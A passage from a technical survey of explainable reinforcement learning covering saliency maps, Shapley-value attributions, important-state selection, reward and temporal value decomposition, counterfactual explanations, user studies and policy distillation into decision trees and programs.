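The second Amidar study tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. In object saliency maps from 1,000 frames of normal play, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak and differed in sign among the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. In maps made by blurring, all five correlations during normal play were negative, from −0.19 to −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. But when the researchers moved the enemies, these correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so most of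 the original association probably came from something else that varied with distance during normal play.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but cannot be relied on to explain it. That seems fair, since the maps did help identify things worth testing. Their agents had no recurrent memory, and they warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents that have it.

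### Scoring the chosen action

The score that Greydanus and colleagues use can also be high for regions that don't affect the agent's choice. Suppose an agent has two actions with logits of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Blurring one region raises both logits by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Blurring another region changes the logits to 1 and 1, which makes each probability 0.5. Both regions get a saliency of ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1, although only blurring the second changes the probabilities.

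*Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced SARFA, a method that focuses on the chosen action. It measures how much that action's probability drops when a region changes. In this example, the drop is 0 for the first region and 0.38 for the second. SARFA then combines the drop with a term based on how the change affects the relative probabilities of the other actions.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared SARFA, the blurring method and three general-purpose methods on agents trained to play four games. These agents estimate action values, so their outputs combine how good the current situation is with how much better one action is than another.

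Their first test randomised the network's weights one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, to see whether the maps changed. The output layer turns the network's internal features into action values, so a map that explains a choice should depend heavily on it. The blur-based maps changed relatively little. Blacking out regions instead of blurring them barely helped, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps far more dependent on the output layer, so the fault was in the original scoring method.

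Huber and colleagues' second test began with a completely hidden screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total, starting with the most salient. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured how quickly the action's value recovered, and also its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent can usually expect in that state. They hid the pixels with black in one version of the test and with random noise in another.

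No method did well on every version. On Pac-Man, with pixels hidden in black, SARFA scored 1.7 for advantage, while a random map scored 0.06. With pixels hidden by noise, SARFA scored −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22. When the researchers made SARFA's maps with noise instead of black, the score on the noise test rose to 1.12, but the results on the black test fell to about the level of a random map. So the maps showed which regions mattered under the kind of disturbance used to make them, and that did not carry over to another kind.

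The best method also depended on which output was being explained. SARFA did best at finding what affected the advantage, while a simple method that blacks out square patches did best for the value of the situation. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the in-game score, although the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good guide to how well the game is going, so it can affect an agent's value estimates without affecting which action the agent ranks highest.

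These methods partly address the criticism, because they can link a map to the action the agent chose, and the tests can identify maps that depend little on the trained network. But they still distort pixels, so they cannot show that an agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel".

### Sharing credit among features

Changing one region at a time can miss information that appears in two places, just as erasing one copy of a stored cue can. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of features. If *v*(*C*) is the result when the agent knows only the features in the set *C*, then feature *i* receives

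$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

where *F* is the full set of *n* features. This is the average change in the result when feature *i* becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. The credits always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Two features that contribute equally to every combination get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the result gets none.

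Suppose an agent holds a key and stands at a door, and each is red or blue with equal probability. The agent opens the door if the colours match and walks past if they don't. In this case both are red, so it opens the door. The probability of opening is 0.5 if we know neither colour or only one of them, and 1 if we know both. Whichever colour we reveal first therefore adds 0 and the second adds 0.5, so each feature's average contribution over the two orders is 0.25.

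However, two features can also get 0.25 each when they work together in quite different ways.

| How the features combine | Neither known | One known | Both known | Credit to each | Drop if one is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values alone can't distinguish these cases. To distinguish them, a researcher can report the probabilities in the middle columns or calculate the *interaction*, which is the result with both features, minus the result with each alone, plus the result with neither. The interaction is 0.5 in the first row, −0.5 in the second and 0 in the third.

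The policy takes a complete state as input, so the researcher also has to decide how the agent would act if it didn't know some of the features. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features:

$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

Here *p*<sup>π</sup>(*s′* | *s<sub>C</sub>*) is how often the agent is in state *s′* when it observes those known values. This avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that the agent never uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes a vehicle that passes two road signs, first "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". The vehicle follows the arrows and ignores the distances. But "10 miles" appears only at the first junction, where the vehicle always turns right, so the distance is enough to predict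 the turn. The method therefore gives the arrow and the distance a credit of 0.25 each.

The alternative is to fill in each hidden feature independently of the known ones. The arrow then scores 0.5 and the distance 0, which matches what the vehicle uses, but this requires feeding the policy signs that do not exist, such as "right, 2 miles". The framework mainly uses the first approach because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. Another stated reason is that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so few features are truly unused. But a score from the first approach shows how informative a feature is about the action and, like the success of a linear probe, does not establish that the agent uses the information.

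### Explaining the action, the return or the prediction

The framework separates three things that a Shapley value can explain. *Behaviour* is the probability of an action. An *outcome* is the agent's average return when some features are hidden from it. A *prediction* is an estimate of the return by an observer who sees only some of the features, while the agent sees all of them. Applying a standard Shapley package to an agent's value function explains predictions, but some earlier studies treated the results as explanations of the agent. Two small examples from Beechey and colleagues show how misleading this can be.

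In the first example, an agent on a small grid always moves north to reach a goal, losing 1 point per step and gaining 10 on arrival. The return is 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's position predicts 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row gets a credit of −0.5. But the agent would go north whether or not it knew its row, so knowing the row affects neither its behaviour nor its outcome.

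The second example is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. An agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every position and no square gets any credit for the prediction. In one position, the agent must block the opponent from completing a line. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome there, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block and could then lose.

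An input can also receive negative credit. In a game where a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, seeing the destination before the pickup reduced the agent's expected return. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to mistakenly drive straight to the destination. The real agent always sees both, so the negative credit describes what the averaged policy would do with partial information, not a weakness in the agent itself.

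Hiding a feature in only one state can also give a different result from hiding it everywhere. In another small grid, knowing the row reduced the expected return in one state because it made a wrong move more likely. When Beechey and colleagues hid features in every state and averaged over the states the agent visits, the row had a credit of 0.64 and the column 1.43. Hiding a feature in one state is useful for explaining a single decision, while hiding it everywhere is useful for deciding which sensors an agent needs.

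*BXRL* (2026) points out that a feature can be central to how the environment works and still get zero outcome credit. For example, a headwind that slows a drone equally on every route may halve the return. It still gets no credit, because outcome credits measure the value of *knowing* about the wind, and knowing about it doesn't help the drone choose a route. *BXRL* also proposes replacing the return with a measure of some behaviour, so that the credits show how much each observed feature contributes to that behaviour.

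The amount of computation is a more practical problem. On a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board, each of the 16 squares is a feature, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 combinations to consider. The framework's paper describes this game, with roughly 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the values for larger problems. *BXRL* describes one such method, FastSVERL, which trains a model that shares computation across states but adds approximation error.

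### Which moments matter

Agents make thousands of choices in a run, and most of them may hardly matter. HIGHLIGHTS, introduced by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir in 2018, picks out important moments to summarise an agent's behaviour. It scores a state by the gap between the best and worst action values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the junction in the lamp maze, the correct turn is worth 8.1 and the wrong turn 0, a gap of 8.1. One square earlier, going forward is worth 7.3 and going back 5.9, a gap of only 1.4. The gap is also small at the start, even though the agent sees the lamp then. The score finds moments when the action matters, but it can miss moments when the agent receives information it will need later.

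It also depends heavily on the comparison with the worst action. The table shows two invented states with four actions each.

| Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, −100 | 110 | 0 | 27.5 |
| 10, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |

In the first state, as when walking beside a cliff, one action would be a disaster but the other three are equally good, so there is little to explain about why the agent preferred one of those three. In the second state, one action is clearly better than the rest. The gap between the best and worst action values is useful for finding danger, while the gap between the best and second-best is more useful for finding decisions that required a particular choice. Both measures require estimating the action values if the agent doesn't compute them.

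Important states often come in groups that look almost the same, so Amir and Amir introduced a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that requires the selected states to differ. Huber and colleagues tested whether ten selected states could stand in for 1,000 states of Pac-Man when ranking 28 settings of a saliency method. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV worked well only when it required the states to be very different. With a weaker requirement, its selections did worse than random ones. The test measured how representative the states were, which is not quite what the method is for, but the result suggests that important moments can give a poor picture of an agent's ordinary behaviour.

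Other methods use rewards to learn which steps matter. Cheng and colleagues divide them into those that study recorded runs and those that interact with the environment. EDGE (2021) describes the policy as a whole by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the relationship between states and reward in recorded runs. AIRS (2023) trains a neural network to estimate how much each state in a particular run contributed to the final reward. Both may fail on states missing from the recorded runs. They may also confuse signs of success with causes of it. If an agent is already winning by step 50, that step will predict a high reward even if nothing the agent does there can affect the result.

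StateMask (2023) avoids some of this by intervening on the agent's actions. It trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the trained agent act or to substitute a random action. The mask learns to randomise the steps where this least harms the final reward. Those steps are unimportant, and the others are critical. Training also has to encourage randomisation, since otherwise the mask could preserve the reward by never intervening.

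This approach can randomise many steps in the same run, so it can detect importance that the gap between action values misses. Suppose an agent passes two buttons and presses both, and pressing either one opens a door worth 10. Skipping just one button doesn't change the return, so both gaps are 0. If a random action presses the button half the time, randising one step doesn't change the return either, but randomising both leaves the door shut in a quarter of runs and reduces the expected return to 7.5. A mask that avoids this loss must leave at least one of the two steps unrandomised. But it may still randomise the other, and then it will mark one press as critical and the other as unimportant, although they are interchangeable.

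The usual test of these methods is to randomise the agent's actions at the steps marked critical and measure how far its reward falls. This favours StateMask, which itself finds critical steps by randomising actions. Huber and colleagues chose not to test saliency maps by deleting the most salient pixels because of a similar bias, as the maps themselves come from deleting pixels. A fairer test would replace the critical actions in some other way, such as with the agent's second choice. Even then, a large fall in reward would show only that the agent's choice at that step affected the result, not why the agent made it.

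### Tracing a choice to training runs

The cause of a choice can also lie in the agent's training. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) study agents trained on a fixed set of recorded trajectories and look for the trajectories that led an agent to choose a particular action. They group similar trajectories, train new agents with one group left out each time, and check which agents choose a different action in the state of interest. If an agent does, the group left out of its training is a candidate explanation for the original choice.

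Researchers can measure the importance of a group of training trajectories, as defined at the start of this section, by removing the group without replacing it, training a new agent, and measuring that agent's action. This method has the same problem with duplicates as blurring part of a screen. If two groups both teach the agent to turn left, removing either one may not change the action, so neither will appear to matter. Retraining also introduces chance, because two agents trained on identical data can differ. Researchers therefore need to know how often the action changes when they retrain on all the data.

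Retraining takes a lot of computation, so other methods try to estimate its effect. *Influence functions* estimate how a model's weights would change if one training example counted for more or less. In reinforcement learning, researchers can apply them to single steps of the agent's past experience. But Cheng and colleagues report that influence functions perform poorly on large language models. They suggest this may be because the calculation needs rough approximations at that scale, because training may not have converged, or because a change in the weights need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour. Researchers can also calculate Shapley values for training examples, but each combination of examples may require another round of training.

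Tracing a choice to training data is even harder when the agent collected the data itself, because leaving out an early run changes the policy, and the new policy then has different experiences. A researcher could delete the run and keep all the later data, which would show how much the final agent depended on that run's contents. Restarting training from that point without the run would also include the effects of everything the run led to, but the result may differ each time because chance affects what the agent does and sees.

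## What the agent expects to follow from its choice

People often explain their choices by what they wanted to happen afterward, whereas an agent's inputs and training runs come before its choice. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* cites an estimate from psychology that about 70% of everyday explanations appeal to intentions. To explain an agent's choice this way, we have to say what it expected each action to lead to, and "expected" can mean three different things.

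Suppose a vehicle has to pass an obstacle. It estimates a value of 1 for going left and 2 for going right, so it goes right. We might want to know:

- what would actually happen if it went left, which a researcher can find out by running a simulator many times
- what its value estimate implies would happen, which may include collisions that were common when it acted at random during training but no longer occur
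- what its network represents as going to happen, such as a collision at a particular place, if it represents any future event at all

A wrong estimate still explains the agent's choice if the agent acts on it. An accurate estimate doesn't show that the network represents any particular event, because the network may only have learned that similar scenes tend to turn out badly. Researchers have to read and change a network's activations to find out what it represents, as they have done with an agent that plays Sokoban. Most methods that explain choices by their consequences describe either what would actually happen or what the value estimates imply, and the two are easy to confuse.

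### Splitting a value by type of reward

A single action value hides the trade-off behind it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the value into one part for each type of reward *c*:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The types usually come from the reward function itself. In a game about landing a spacecraft, for example, they include crashing, fuel for the main engine and speed. For the vehicle, the parts might look like this:

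| | Progress | Fuel | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| Right | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right minus left | −3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The last row lists the reasons for and against going right, written Δ<sub>c</sub>. Some agents have ten or more types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. They first add up the disadvantages of the chosen action to get a total *d*. Then they find the smallest set of advantages *M* that outweighs it:

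$$\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

Here *d* is 3 and the advantage in collision risk is 4, so collision risk alone is a sufficient reason to go right. The method also finds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every advantage in *M* necessary. It removes the smallest advantage from *M* and looks for disadvantages that outweigh what is left. Removing collision risk leaves nothing, so slower progress is enough, and the explanation is that lower collision risk outweighs slower progress.

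The explanation can omit more differences when there are more reward types. If the differences are 5, 4, 1, −6 and −1, the disadvantages total 7, and the advantages of 5 and 4 together outweigh them. Without the 4, the disadvantage of 6 would outweigh the remaining 5. The explanation therefore needs only the 5, the 4 and the −6.

The result depends on how the designer divides the reward. If collisions with cars and collisions with pedestrians are separate types, each with an advantage of 2, neither is sufficient alone. Each part also combines probability with severity, so the −4 for collision risk could be a 40% chance of losing 10 or a 4% chance of losing 100.

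The parts also have to describe the same future. After a step from state *s* to state *s′*, Juozapaitis and colleagues move each *Q<sub>c</sub>*(*s*, *a*) towards

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+}),\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

where *r<sub>c</sub>* is the reward of type *c* on that step. The next action *a*<sup>+</sup> is the best one overall, and every part uses it. They prove that if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy.

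An older method called HRA instead calculates each part of the value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that part's type of reward. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run at once. For every other action, the treasure estimate was calculated as if the agent would then take the treasure, and the gold estimate as if it would then collect gold, so the total was higher for waiting. Splitting the value into parts exposed this fault. The estimates were useless as a forecast, but they did cause the agent's behaviour, because it chose its actions by adding them up.

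*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a subtler mismatch in an agent that plays a simple strategy game. For many attacks on enemies, the agent predicted a large penalty for damage to friendly forts, although it seemed never to attack a friendly fort if it had another option. The paper traces this "paranoia" to SARSA, the training algorithm, which learns the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring. During training the agent sometimes attacked friendly forts at random, and its estimates still included the penalty for those attacks after they had stopped.

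### Counting the states ahead

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* splits a value by future state instead. For each state and action, it keeps a *belief map* **H**, which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, discounted for delay. The map learns alongside *Q*, from the same experience:

$$\mathbf H(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbf H(s,a)+\alpha\big(\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbf H(s',a^{+})-\mathbf H(s,a)\big)$$

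Here α is the learning rate, and **1**<sub>s,a</sub> is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. This is the usual update for *Q* with a count in place of the reward. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action and adding the results gives back *Q*. In the lamp maze, the map for turning left at the junction after a green lamp contains 1 for the turn, 0.9 for the next move and 0.81 for the move into the exit. Only the last move earns a reward, which is 10, so *Q* is again 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

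The match is exact throughout training if the agent stores *Q* and **H** in tables that both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. In larger problems, a second neural network has to learn the map, and the match is no longer guaranteed. Checking that the map gives the right *Q* is then only a partial test, because many different maps give the same *Q*.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* compares these maps with simulated runs. One of its blackjack agents learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands and played badly. The agent's map gave more weight to going bust after drawing a card, which explains why it tended to stop early. A simulation shows how such an agent's hands would turn out, while the map shows the outcomes that went into its estimates.

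The map and the simulations also differed for an agent balancing a pole on a cart. Simulations from one exact position always produced the same run, but the map was spread over many possible futures. The paper suggests this is because the agent sees its position only roughly, as one of 162 combinations of ranges, and the outcome is very sensitive to the exact starting point.

### Whether values alone can reveal the expected outcome

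*What Did You Think Would Happen?* also argues that researchers have to collect this information during training. Its theorem states that in any environment with more than one optimal policy, nobody can work out the intended outcome from the action values afterwards. The proof uses an example in which an agent goes up or down, then chooses between up and down again. It gets 2 for repeating its first move and 1 for switching. Without discounting, both first moves are worth 2, so knowing that the start is worth 2 doesn't reveal which route the agent will take.

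The argument assumes that two routes have the same value and that we know only their values. It doesn't really need the first assumption. A value of 5 could mean a certain reward of 5 or an even chance of 10 or nothing, whether or not another action has the same value, so we can't work out the range of possible futures from the value alone.

The assumption that we have only values matters much more. If we also know the rules of the environment and have the full table of values, the ambiguity in the example mostly disappears. If the agent goes up, we know the next state. Going up again is worth 2 there and going down is worth 1, so the agent will go up again. The tie leaves only the first move uncertain, and we can determine that move by watching the agent or by checking how its program breaks ties.

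This shows what would actually happen, which differs from the future implied by the agent's estimates if training left them wrong, as it did for the weaker blackjack agent. There is a good case for recording outcomes during training to capture that implied future. But the theorem covers only the network's output values, so it doesn't rule out recovering expected outcomes from the weights or activations.

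The word "any" is also too strong. If two actions have exactly the same effect, they have the same value and there is more than one optimal policy, but the outcome is not in doubt. One example proves that no method based on values alone works everywhere, but it doesn't prove that every such method fails wherever there is a tie.

A belief map shows which future states contributed to a value, and it would look the same whether or not the agent's network represented those states. The agent never uses the map to choose an action, so the paper's description of it as showing what the agent intends is generous.

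### Splitting a value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace the single value with a list of the rewards expected at each of the next *N* steps, plus a total for everything later. In their example, a drone can fly up to reach a treasure worth 4 on the fourth step after its move, or down to collect a coin worth 1 on each of those four steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lists are:

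| | Now | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes pay 4 before discounting, so the drone prefers down only because the rewards come sooner.

To train the network, Towers and colleagues use the reward the agent has just received as the target for the first entry. The targets for the rest are the entries predicted for the next state, discounted and shifted along by one place. They also tried training the network only on the total, but the separate entries did not converge to the right values. We would expect this if many different futures can have the same total.

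This method requires a new agent, so Towers and colleagues used existing agents as teachers to train replacements in three Atari games. In one set of runs, the replacements scored 399 in Breakout (their teachers scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman (2,433). The new agents choose actions by adding up the list, so the list describes the values behind their choices. But a replacement with a similar score may still make different choices from its teacher, or make the same choices for different reasons.

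In Space Invaders, the lists showed an expected reward every eight or nine steps. The predictions were sharp for the first two rewards and more spread out for later ones. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly sooner with firing, and after that the predictions were almost the same. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire soon afterwards.

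Ruggeri and colleagues predict events as well as rewards. For an event such as refuelling, they estimate the probability that it happens exactly *h* steps after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

$$E_h^{\pi}(s,a)=P\big(\text{event at step }h\mid s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\big)$$

Training a separate predictor for an existing policy avoids the need to retrain the agent. The predictor describes what would happen under that policy, even if the agent's own value estimates imply something different.

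They tested this on a taxi that uses one unit of fuel for every attempted move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. A single pair of values would not have shown that having one unit less fuel changes the route.

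The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. However, depending on the event, the largest error ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and from about 0.2 to 0.78 for actions it did not choose. The errors for unchosen actions matter when someone asks "why not the other action?", because a probability that is wrong by 0.78 could easily reverse the explanation.

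### What the agent does after the other action

As with the forced step back in the corridor, the effect of a different action depends on what the agent does next, so the answer to "why not the other action?" does too. Suppose the agent in the lamp maze had turned right after a green lamp. If it would then have carried on to the dead end, turning right is worth 0, and the agent turned left "because it would never have got out the other way". If it would have come back and taken the left arm, turning right is worth about 6.6, and the agent turned left only "because the other way would have taken two moves longer".

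The usual approach is to change one action and then let the agent follow its own policy, as an ordinary action value already assumes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses this approach in a visual explanation called COViz. At each point in a simulated run, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it continue for several steps, and then returns it to the original state. Viewers see the result side by side with what follows from the agent's preferred action. In the paper's driving simulation, the comparison lasts seven steps, because a shorter one might end before any difference appears and a longer one would depend more on later decisions.

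COViz can also select the most important comparisons for a summary, scoring each by the difference between the values of the two final states. A skilled agent may recover quickly from one bad action, as with the delayed shot in Seaquest, which makes the action look unimportant. That score is reasonable for a single mistake, but someone who asks "why not go the other way?" often has a whole alternative route in mind.

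*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* builds a policy around the user's alternative. In its example, the user asks why an agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the values of the actions the user asked about:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

where *Q<sub>t</sub>* contains the agent's own values and *Q<sub>I</sub>* the bonus. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, by a factor of

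$$w=e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

where *d* is the distance and σ is a setting the researcher chooses. With a small σ, the simulated agent soon goes back to its own policy. With a large σ, it follows the user's suggestion for longer. The researcher can therefore change the answer without changing the question, so an explanation of this kind should state how long the alternative lasts. The method then simulates both policies and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them.

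To keep the explanation simple, the method can use only the most likely run under each policy. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this ignores much of what could happen. In one state of their taxi example, the best action is to go south, and the most likely outcome is that the taxi delivers its passenger without refuelling. But traffic would make it run out of fuel about half the time, and an explanation based on the most likely run would leave this out.

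*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compares complete descriptions of what an agent does with contrastive ones, which describe only where the agent differs from a policy readers already know. Contrastive descriptions can be shorter, but readers have to look up the rest in the known policy. In the paper's user study, contrastive descriptions were generally no better than complete ones.

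### What people learned from these explanations

In user studies, explanations based on consequences have helped people describe an agent or work out what it values. There is little evidence that they help people predict its next action, and people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much they learned from it. Many methods have not been tested with users. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers, of which only 16 included a user study.

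An early paper, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, showed example explanations to 82 people, who tended to prefer those about the whole policy to those about a single action. It measured only preferences, and did not measure whether either kind of explanation helped people understand the agent.

Anderson and colleagues tested how well 124 people with no background in AI could describe and predict an agent's decisions. Participants watched the agent make 14 decisions about which of four targets to attack. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing each action's value broken down by type of reward, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

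People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who didn't (*p* = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (*p* = 0.086). Only eight people noticed that the agent was too sensitive to the risk of damaging friendly forts, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Part of the overall gain may have come from how the researchers introduced the bars, because they described them as predictions of the agent's future score, and participants earned points for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score.

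Participants also predicted each decision before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation, which tested whether they could apply earlier explanations to a new situation. No group improved over time, and the best group varied from one decision to the next. On three decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate and those who saw neither were the most accurate. The extra information also took time to use. People who saw both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

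Amitai and colleagues ran two studies of how well people could work out an agent's preferences. They trained three driving agents that placed different values on changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants saw COViz, reward decomposition or both, and ranked the agents' preferences. In both studies, participants did better with the combination than with either explanation alone. This makes sense, because reward bars show only what an agent values, and COViz shows only the resulting behaviour.

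In 2025, Towers and colleagues gave 100 people a harder version of this task, using four agents they had trained to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, choosing the agent's goal from these four. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

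| Explanation | Correct goals | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with it they identified the agent's goal little better than by guessing. They rated the list of expected rewards lowest, yet their accuracy with it was the second highest. This was mostly because they identified the agent trying to lose a life about half the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance.

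Towers and colleagues acknowledge that four questions per explanation is a small number and that they did not check whether participants kept paying attention. The task also favours explanations about the future, since a goal is easier to recognise from a sequence of events than from one action. The study had no group that only watched the agents play. The most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing, so some or all of its advantage may have come from showing participants more of the agent's behaviour.

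## Simpler policies that stand in for the network

Researchers can train a simpler policy to imitate a network, then read that policy instead of explaining the network's choices one by one. They call this *policy distillation*. The network is the *teacher*, and the *student* is usually a decision tree, a short program or a finite-state machine. A decision tree is a set of branching yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and each sequence of answers leads to an action.

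*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) includes a program small enough to check by hand. It plays MountainCar, in which a car sits in a valley and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on its right. The program computes three scores from the car's position *p* and velocity *v*, and takes the action with the highest score.

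| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575 |
| Do nothing | −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054 |

The bottom of the valley is near *p* = −0.5. When the car moves right at a speed of 0.03 there, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the program pushes right. When it moves left at the same speed, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the program pushes left. Except at very low speeds, the program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which makes each swing higher than the last.

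### What a successful imitation shows

If a student nearly always picks the same action as the network, people can use it to predict what the network will do in similar situations. They can also run the student in place of the network, and reading the student then shows how the decisions are made. But neither use requires the network to work the way the student does.

In the lamp maze, a decision tree fitted to the wall-hugging agent's recorded actions could predict every turn from the lamp's colour, which the network does not use at the junction. It is therefore worth comparing a simpler policy with the network after interventions as well as in ordinary runs.

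A student may also rely on different inputs than its teacher does. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the student trees outperformed the network they imitated. The paper suggests that the trees made better use of variables describing how the grid was connected, while the network relied on how heavily loaded the lines were. Other possible reasons it gives are that the network was only partly trained and still chose its actions partly at random, and that the trees trained only on states where the grid was under strain.

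Equal scores are even weaker evidence that a simpler policy reflects how the network works. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a tree to imitate a network that balances a pendulum. The tree balances it equally well, but it switches force abruptly while the network applies force smoothly. *Code to Control* (2026) uses a language model to write game-playing programs without imitating any network. These programs did better on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby than networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A program can therefore match or beat a network's score without containing any information about the network.

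### How VIPER builds a tree

The best-known method for distilling a policy into a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher several times and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
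3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the teacher's action from the state.
4. Run the new tree and record the states *it* visits. Label each one with the action the teacher would have taken there, and add these to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 (80 rounds in all for the game Pong), then keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 4 matters because a student's mistakes lead to states that the teacher seldom visits. Without this step, the tree would have few or no examples of how to recover. The idea comes from DAgger, an earlier algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) presented in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

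VIPER adds the weighting in step 2. The chance of drawing a state *s* is proportional to

$$w(s)=V^{*}(s)-\min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where *V*\* is the return to expect if the teacher acts, and the second term is the value of the worst action available. If the teacher always takes its best action, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to find important moments. In the lamp maze, it is 8.1 at the junction and 1.4 one square earlier, so a record of the junction is nearly six times as likely to enter the training set. If the teacher has no action values, VIPER uses the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.

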